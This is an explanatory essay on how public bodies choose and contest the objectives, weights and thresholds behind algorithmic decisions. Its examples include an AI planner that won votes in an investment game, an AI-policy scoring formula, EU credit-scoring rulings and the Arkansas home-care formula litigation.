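Four people play an investment game for real money. Each round, they get coins that they can keep or put in a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" pays it out according to some rule. In the unequal versions, one player gets 10 coins a round and the other three get fewer.

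The researchers compared the program's rule with three familiar ones. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6:

| Rule | What the payout depends on | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, everyone gets the same | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8 | 3.2 |
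| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three have weaknesses. Under the first, people can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, and in an early experiment contributions fell over time. The second preserves the initial inequality. Under the third, the richer player in this example gets back only half of the 5 coins they put in, which gives them a good reason to keep their money.

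The researchers built simulated players that imitated how real people had played and voted, then trained the planner to find rules that won these players' votes. They tested the trained planner on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played under two rules and voted on which to use in a bonus round.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
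| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. When everyone started equal, it was clearly more popular than the liberal egalitarian rule, with 64.5% of the votes. Under the greatest inequality it got 47.4%, close enough to half that the difference could be chance.

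The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They didn't reward the poorer players enough for giving most of the little they had. But the program had learned from thousands of earlier games, so the 63.3% doesn't show that it would beat experienced officials.

Koster and colleagues argue that their method spares researchers from choosing an objective for each problem. That is partly true, since they did not have to decide how much lost output equality is worth, whereas the AI Economist's designers did. But they chose to count votes, and a vote records which rule someone prefers, not how strongly. Suppose a new rule gives three players one more coin each and takes five from the fourth. It wins by three votes to one, although the group loses two coins overall. It would win by the same margin if it took only one coin from the fourth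 player, so counting votes does not favor the milder version.

The richer player, who was the minority in the game, had some protection, but only because the fund needed that player's coins. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had the votes. The richer player then stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, which made the rule unpopular. Patients with a rare blood type have nothing to withhold, so a majority could ignore them without losing anything.

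The researchers acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, which is again a choice of weights. The researchers also say they don't support "AI government" and that elected officials should decide which policies to carry out.

### The public's view as one term in a formula

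An organiser can also combine public opinion with other considerations, and then has to decide how much it counts. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for packages of measures against three harms from AI in the news: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures in an earlier study. The program scores each package like this:

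Score = a × harm reduction − b × cost + c × public support

The researchers estimated the reduction in harm by having a language model rewrite short stories about the future as if the measures were law. A model then rated how severe and widespread the remaining harm was. The researchers adjusted these ratings to match those of ordinary people, and the adjusted ratings matched people's average ratings fairly well. But in the larger set of human ratings, individuals hardly agreed with one another, so the averages hide a lot of disagreement.

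The four researchers rated the costs themselves. For public support, the program uses how strongly people agreed with each measure multiplied by the priority they gave it. The researchers tried seven sets of weights, including these:

| Weights on harm, cost and support | Average number of measures chosen |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1 |
| Harm only | 11 |
| Harm and cost, half each | 3 |
| Harm and support, half each | 7 |
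| Half on support, a quarter each on the others | 2 |

Adding public support to the objective, alongside harm and cost, reduced the average package from three measures to one. This is odd because the public liked most of the measures. For political manipulation, 23 of the 31 proposals had an average agreement above 6 out of 7.

This is probably because the formula adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public support. The most popular measure, making technology companies open about how they collect and use data, scored 19.74. The next, making news publishers open about their use of AI, scored 18.90. A package with both has average support of 19.32, so adding a very popular measure lowers the support score and raises the cost. Barnett and colleagues chose an average so that the program wouldn't gain by selecting everything. That is a sensible reason, but the public doesn't get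 an equal say even though the formula's three terms have the same weight.

Any one researcher could also veto a proposal by rating it legally or technically impossible, and the program then excluded it whenever it took cost into account. This removed nine of the 31 proposals on political manipulation, including labels on AI-generated social media posts, which had the sixth-highest public support. Some exclusions are easy to defend. A law that punished false news, for example, could violate freedom of speech. But the researchers agreed only moderately in their cost ratings, so one researcher's rating could override strong public support.

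Barnett and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They say that their raters weren't representative and that a real project should have policymakers and other suitable experts judge costs. They also suggest a different process, in which experts would first remove impossible proposals, the program would search for packages that reduce harm, a panel would estimate the costs, and the public would then vote on the remaining measures. The public would make the final decision instead of supplying a third of a formula, but could choose only from the measures that the experts and the program had left in.

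### Do the organisers keep the important choices?

Critics of participatory design have long asked who starts a project, who benefits from it and how far the researchers shape what participants can say. Shirali and colleagues cite Mona Sloane and colleagues' warning about "participation washing", in which designers boast of participation that was insincere, deceptive or without people's consent. They also note that researchers don't agree on how to put participation into practice, citing Abeba Birhane and colleagues and Fernando Delgado and colleagues.

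None of the four projects looks deceptive, and all of them publish their limits. But the organisers did keep many of the choices that decide results:

| Project | Participants decided | Organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Food charity | Weights on the factors, and each group's share of the votes | Which groups took part, the final list of factors and the voting rule |
| Theory of shared objectives | How much they dislike inequality | The list of objectives, and adding everyone's values equally |
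| Investment game | Which of two rules they preferred | The game, the players' starting coins and the use of majority votes |
| Policies on AI in the news | The proposals and their ratings | The formula, its weights, the costs and the vetoes |

The food charity gave participants the most say, because they decided how much influence each group should have, including their own. But the researchers had chosen the Borda rule, and when they asked about alternatives, one participant answered, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". That participant's agreement is weak support for the rule, because they couldn't think of another option.

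The researchers have reasonable replies. Shirali and colleagues note that a short list of objectives keeps the problem solvable and lets them prove how much could be lost through participation. Lee and colleagues took the factors from earlier interviews with people connected to the charity, and planned an online version where participants could comment on the factors, the groups and the measures of success. Barnett and colleagues point out that setting weights openly at the start makes the organisers accountable for them. Some choices also have to come before any vote, because someone must decide who may vote before a group can vote on its own membership.

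These replies explain why organisers keep some choices, but not why they should keep the most important ones. Food pantry clients had no vote, although they had more at stake than the donors, who had 11% of the votes. Contacting the clients would have been difficult, and the researchers planned to include them next time. Organisers also kept important choices in the kidney exercise, where the Board later added its own goals, and in the public constitution for a language model, where they chose the measure of agreement.

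An auditor can test how much influence participants had by rerunning the tool with other answers they might have given. In the repair-grants example, the balance between health and energy bills couldn't change which of the two leading rules ranked first. If the council had asked thousands of residents only about that balance, their answers would have made no difference, but answers to a question about speed could have changed the choice of rule.

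## Can people challenge the objective as well as the decision?

People who had no vote on an objective may still want to challenge it once the rule is in use. Most legal rights, and most research on contestability, deal with case-level challenges, in which one person tries to get one decision changed. A few legal routes allow people to challenge the rule itself, but these mostly concern how an agency adopted the rule and whether it gave reasons, and leave the agency free to choose the same weights again.

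### Two people and a threshold

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats a decision as contestable if it is wrong by the decision maker's own standards. In the paper's model, a decision maker wants to know something it can't observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and sets a threshold for how likely that must be. A program then estimates the likelihood from the person's data. People can challenge the estimate but not the threshold.

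Suppose a council offers home care to anyone whose estimated chance of a serious fall within a year is above 40%. Erin's chance is estimated at 35%, but her file leaves out a stroke that would have raised it to 50%, so she has a good case for challenging the decision. Frank's chance is also estimated at 35%, and his file is complete. He thinks the council should help anyone above 30%, but the framework gives him no grounds to challenge the threshold.

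The threshold is a value choice, and one can work out its size. If p is the chance of a fall, a council that compares the two possible mistakes will offer care when:

p × harm of refusing someone who then falls > (1 − p) × cost of unneeded care

A threshold of 40% therefore implies that the first mistake is 1.5 times as bad as the second (0.6 / 0.4). Frank's 30% implies that it is 2.3 times as bad, so he and the council disagree about an outcome weight.

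Freiesleben and colleagues accept that setting the threshold is an ethical decision, but they say they leave such norms aside. They do so because most disputes never reach a court, so the person challenging a decision has to persuade the decision maker, and it is easier to hold an agency to its own principles than to change them.

They list three kinds of evidence that should be persuasive: a wrong fact in the file, a relevant fact that the model did not use, and disagreement between equally good models. The last comes closest to a challenge to the rule. If five equally accurate models put Frank's risk at 35%, 38%, 42%, 44% and 45%, three of them would have qualified him for care, and he was refused only because the council happened to use one of the other two. But if Frank won on this ground, the decision about his care would change and the threshold would stay at 40%.

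Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar distinction. They define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They put questions about the model as a whole, including whether it is fair or measures the right thing, under "justification" instead. One of their examples is the health-risk score that predicted costs instead of needs.

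The work also falls to different people under the two headings. Someone who contests a decision has to find the error, while developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable. Huang and Grote think experts should check the model and the public should be assured that they have. That is sensible for accuracy, which few people can test for themselves. It is less convincing for values, because a statistician has no special authority on how bad it is to leave Frank without care.

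Kars Alfrink and colleagues gave a wider account in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023). They want systems to be open to human intervention from the first plans to everyday use. Their framework includes requests for human review, tools that let outsiders examine a system, and development methods that let opponents take part. Frank could then dispute the threshold before the council bought the software. But their account doesn't specify when a challenge should succeed, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues give a test that an appeals officer could apply.

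### European rights against automated decisions

European Union law has two main sources of rights here, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Safeguards including human review and a right to contest the decision | May 2018 |
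| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| AI Act Article 27 | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. For years, companies that calculated credit scores could argue that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Customers can therefore challenge the company that calculates the score, but each customer still challenges her own score rather than the formula.

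SCHUFA had refused to tell the customer what went into her score and how much each element weighed, claiming this was a trade secret. The court ruled on such claims in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused another customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

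The court also said that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. That explanation is probably better for the customer. But if a company told her that an extra €200 of monthly income would have got her the contract, she still wouldn't know why income counts as much as it does. A value audit needs the formula as well as the plain explanation.

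Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* extends the right to an explanation to some decisions in which a person has the final say. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. That list includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, but not programs that only write tax schedules.

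It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment that postponed many of the Act's duties took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so it keeps its original date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), says the rules for those systems apply from 2 December 2027.

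Article 27, which is in the postponed part, will require public bodies and some private firms to describe whom a high-risk system is likely to affect, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and where to complain, and to notify a regulator of the results. An agency could do all this without giving a reason for any weight. In assessing its home-care tool, the council would presumably mention the risk that someone like Frank goes without help, but it would not have to explain why the threshold is 40%.

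Europeans can sometimes challenge a whole system under human rights law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud. The claimants included civil society groups and a trade union. The court found that the law behind the system didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. This rule-level challenge succeeded because the system went beyond a legal limit, but most disputes about weights are between options that are all legal.

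### Comments and courts in the United States

American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and respond to the significant ones. This procedure, called notice and comment, lets people challenge the objective itself, including the weights and the set of options.

Commenters may have less influence than this suggests. Jones and Ünel write in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies do most of their work on a rule before they take comments, and that industry and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit.

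Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that agencies already have to explain the assumptions and methods of any mathematical model they rely on, and fully defend any part that someone challenges.

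A challenger could therefore attack a weight that nobody explained, such as the 20-year horizon in the repair-grants example. A weight with a reasonable explanation is much harder to attack, because judges don't choose policy. Even when the explanation is missing, a court will usually send the rule back to the agency, which can then supply a reason and adopt the same weight.

### The Arkansas home-care formula

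A case from Arkansas shows what a challenge to procedure can achieve. In January 2016, the state began using a formula instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home help to give people with physical disabilities and frail older people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The formula led to large cuts. In October 2016, a federal judge ruled that a letter to a 90-year-old recipient hadn't adequately explained why the state was cutting her hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. The challenge succeeded in her case and the department rewrote its letters, but the formula stayed in place.

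Seven other recipients then challenged how the state had adopted the formula. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them and held that they didn't have to use the department's own appeals first. The ruling on appeals matters for people challenging a rule itself, because internal appeals usually cover only whether staff applied the rule correctly.

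In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the public notice did not mention the nature and significance of the new formula. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that he barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Seven people had sued, but the ruling affected a programme with about 8,800 recipients. Griffen did not rule that the cuts were too deep or that the formula measured need badly. The state would probably have won if its notice had clearly described the same formula.

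The department then issued an emergency rule, which let it keep using the formula without public notice. (The Board that changed the American lung score in 2025 also used an emergency procedure.) The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency by leaving it with no way to assess people. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019. The chief justice, who dissented, thought the department had got round the order by going to the legislature.

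By then the state had readopted the formula, this time after public comments and five hearings, and Griffen had lifted his ban. The new rule made the department's appeal against the original ruling moot, so the appeal ended without a decision, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) explains. In January 2019 the state switched to a different method, but it is unclear whether the hearings influenced the change.

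The recipients gained time and a public process in which the department had to defend its formula, but they gained no control over what the formula valued. Legal Aid of Arkansas soon received complaints about the new method from about 30 people whom the state had removed from the programme because their needs were too great or too small. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later suit over cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

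A similar dispute has since started in Nebraska, where a man whose condition hadn't changed lost 35% of his funding after the state reassessed him with a new tool. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, which gives only his side, says his suit alleges that the state never explained the cut and that it used secret criteria it should have adopted through public rulemaking. Raising both complaints makes sense, because a letter explaining the cut would address only the first.

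### When buying software makes policy

Arkansas did hold a rulemaking, though it handled it badly. Agencies that buy a finished system often don't hold one. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that such a purchase makes policy, because choosing what a system predicts, which data it learns from and how it treats errors amounts to choosing goals and values. The agency gets these choices through a contract, which federal law exempts from notice and comment. Usually only a company that lost the bidding can challenge the contract, and the people the agency will use the system on have no standing to object.

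Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from 2002, when the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops serving East African Muslims from taking food stamps. A program had flagged the shops' sales as likely fraud because of large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. These patterns had innocent explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without transport made fewer but larger purchases (sometimes a whole goat for $150), and customers ordered meat by price instead of weight. Each shop could have explained its own sales in a case-level challenge, but Mulligan and Bamberger are more interested in the choice to use one model of normal shopping for everybody, which they call a policy decision.

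Agencies often can't explain these choices. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how to judge its success, so they had none to give someone challenging the objective.

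Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat design choices as policymaking when those choices limit the agency's later discretion or settle a question of values. The agency would then need expert advice, public input and a reasoned explanation for the choice. They also recommend "contestable design", meaning software that shows users its value-laden settings and prompts them to reconsider those settings.

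Their argument is strong when a purchase sets something like the council's 40% threshold, but it is harder to apply to software that changes often. If every update needed public comment, an agency might leave a known error in place to avoid the procedure. A workable version would probably require comment only when someone changes the objective, a weight, a proxy or a threshold.

Purchasing rules also make the objective harder to challenge. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, Goodwin and Salem explain that agencies buy most AI through a fast route for commercial products, which treats the government as an ordinary customer who can't demand information about training data or model weights (the numbers inside a model, not welfare weights). They would move AI that supports rulemaking to a slower route that lets agencies negotiate for this information. This would help with bought models,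 but an agency can publish its own instructions to the model without a vendor's permission, and these may reveal more about its aims.

### Rules with unknown authors

A challenger first has to know that there is something to challenge, and Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't disclose AI drafting in particular rulemakings. Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity", meaning they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Dooling argues that this presumption was tolerable when one could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules, but that contractors had already weakened that assumption and AI undermines it completely.

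The worry about contractors is older than the worry about language models. Dooling and Potter's *Regulatory Body Shops* warns that firms which help agencies write rules can have conflicts of interest and lower the quality of an agency's reasoning. It also accepts that some agencies hire such firms because they lack the staff to do the work. Much the same is true of language models, although their use may not leave a record the way a contractor's invoices do.

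Lawyers disagree about what would happen if a challenger did find out. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that merely approves a model's choice has failed in its duty to deliberate. They cite a DOGE plan that gave a person 12 minutes to review each proposal. Jones and Ünel think judges probably won't ask how the agency used AI if the rule looks well reasoned and answers the main comments, unless something outside the rule makes them suspicious.

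These views are compatible, since Ascher and Lewis describe what the law arguably requires and Jones and Ünel predict what judges will do. If the prediction is right, the presumption will hinder challenges about values the most, because checking may expose an invented fact, but the text doesn't show whether a weight came from a model or an official.

### What registers and impact assessments disclose

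Several governments publish information about their algorithms without waiting for a lawsuit. In principle, this could give people the facts they need to challenge the rules themselves.

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate certain decisions, and to publish the results. Departments must explain why they want the system and how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or finances, but they do not have to publish any weights. Their answers produce an impact level from 1 to 4, which determines the safeguards.

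Compliance seems to have been patchy. By spring 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University had listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while the federal website had only about twenty assessments. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the requirement doesn't cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many uses go unassessed.

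The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Departments use this standard form to record a tool's purpose, its expected benefits and the alternatives they considered. The entry on alternatives is useful because it bears on the option set. But departments were slow to fill in the form. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by January.

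The Netherlands has a public algorithm register and a separate human rights assessment. The assessment comes closest to addressing the objective, with questions for officials about which public values are behind the use of an algorithm, whether they can rank those values, and which other values might suffer. But the Netherlands Court of Audit found in October 2024 that government bodies had registered only 5% of the 433 AI systems they reported, and had not assessed the risks of more than half.

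The public doesn't routinely learn from any of these schemes how much weight a tool gives one group or outcome relative to another, partly because the schemes' designers were thinking about risk. A tool can be low-risk, in that it is accurate and secure, and still give very little weight to somebody's interests. Weights can be published, as the American kidney committee showed when it released four complete sets before choosing any.

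### Publishing the weights

The simplest reform would be to publish the weights with a reason for each. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) suggests requiring police departments to state their priorities in a form that software can read, such as a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Anyone could then test whether a system matched the stated policy, ideally before the department bought it. Mayer is an independent researcher, and nobody has tried the proposal on a real police force. Jones and Ünel more modestly propose that agencies using AI to write rules disclose which model they used, what they gave it and how they checked the results, and invite comments on their design choices.

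The usual objection to disclosure is that people will game the system, and cities have used it to refuse requests for records about their algorithms. This is a fair reason to withhold the signals in a fraud detector, because people can change their behaviour to avoid them. It applies much less to welfare weights, because knowing that poverty counts for 3 and not 1.5 doesn't help a family appear poorer unless the agency fails to check incomes. In the repair-grants example, publishing the formula would encourage tenants to file more complaints about damp, but the problem there is that complaints are a proxy people can inflate. An agency could keep a few signals secret and show them to an independent auditor, as the Court of Justice requires with trade secrets, while publishing everything about whose interests count.

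Publication might also change what officials write down. If an unpopular weight is certain to make the news, they may prefer a vague rule with no numbers, which is harder to audit. A duty to give reasons therefore has to cover rules without formulas too.

### A right to have alternatives run

People can object to published weights, but to object usefully they need to show what a different weight would do. Huang and Grote suggest that people who contest a decision should be able to put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. This idea could be extended from a person's data to the rule's settings. For example, a residents' group could ask the council to rerun the repair-grants tool with a 10-year horizon, which would change the winning option. The council would then have to publish the result and explain why it preferred 20 years, even if the group hadn't proved that 10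 is right.

Requests often need little computing, now that simulations such as the MIT team's for kidneys take seconds. Staff time is the larger burden, because someone has to translate a vague request into settings, check the output and explain it. A council might limit each group to ten runs, or combine similar requests. Agencies could also release the code and suitable data so that outsiders can do the work, though health or welfare records would often be too private to release.

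Reruns can vary only what the tool's designers made adjustable. If the tool has no data on informal work, no setting will show what happens when informal income counts. A rerun that changes the winner also isn't evidence that the original choice was wrong, though opponents may well present it that way. The best safeguard is to publish results for a range of weights, along with the switching value (the weight at which the winner changes), so that nobody can pick out one convenient run.

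### Who may bring the challenge?

A bad weight may do a group great harm even if it harms each person only a little. Few people will sue over a small loss, and those with most at stake may be too ill or poor to sue. Letting organisations sue would help. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that European consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. These actions are against businesses, so they probably won't help someone with a complaint about a welfare agency.

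Groups don't always speak for the people they claim to represent, and the people most affected may not be well organised. Property owners near a proposed data center can pay a lawyer more easily than seasonal workers can. Courts could require an organisation to show some connection with the people concerned, but public funding for legal aid would help more. Lawyers from Legal Aid brought the Arkansas case, and it is hard to imagine the seven recipients bringing it alone.

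Collective challenges can also stop a programme for everyone. When the Arkansas ban ended, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The department blamed the order, but Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, replied that nurses could have gone back to using their judgement. The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime, so a court that suspends a formula should also say what replaces it.

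### Rules that expire

At present, a weight stays in force until somebody successfully challenges it. If it expired after five years, the agency would have to defend it again with evidence about who had gained and lost. Expiry dates would suit weights based on forecasts, such as those for organ allocation, because five years of results can show whether the forecasts were right.

But expiry is risky when a rule protects people. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under which many of its regulations would have expired if it failed to review them in time. An official who disliked a regulation could have let it expire by not reviewing it. Critics also objected that the reviews would overwhelm the staff and that useful protections would disappear by accident. The department withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect.

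A review date would give affected people a regular chance to argue for a different weight without first having to find a mistake in a public notice. The rule would stay in force, but on that date the agency would have to publish the results so far, run the alternatives that people asked for and give fresh reasons for its weights. If the agency missed the date, affected people could ask a court to order the review, but they would still have no right to a different weight.
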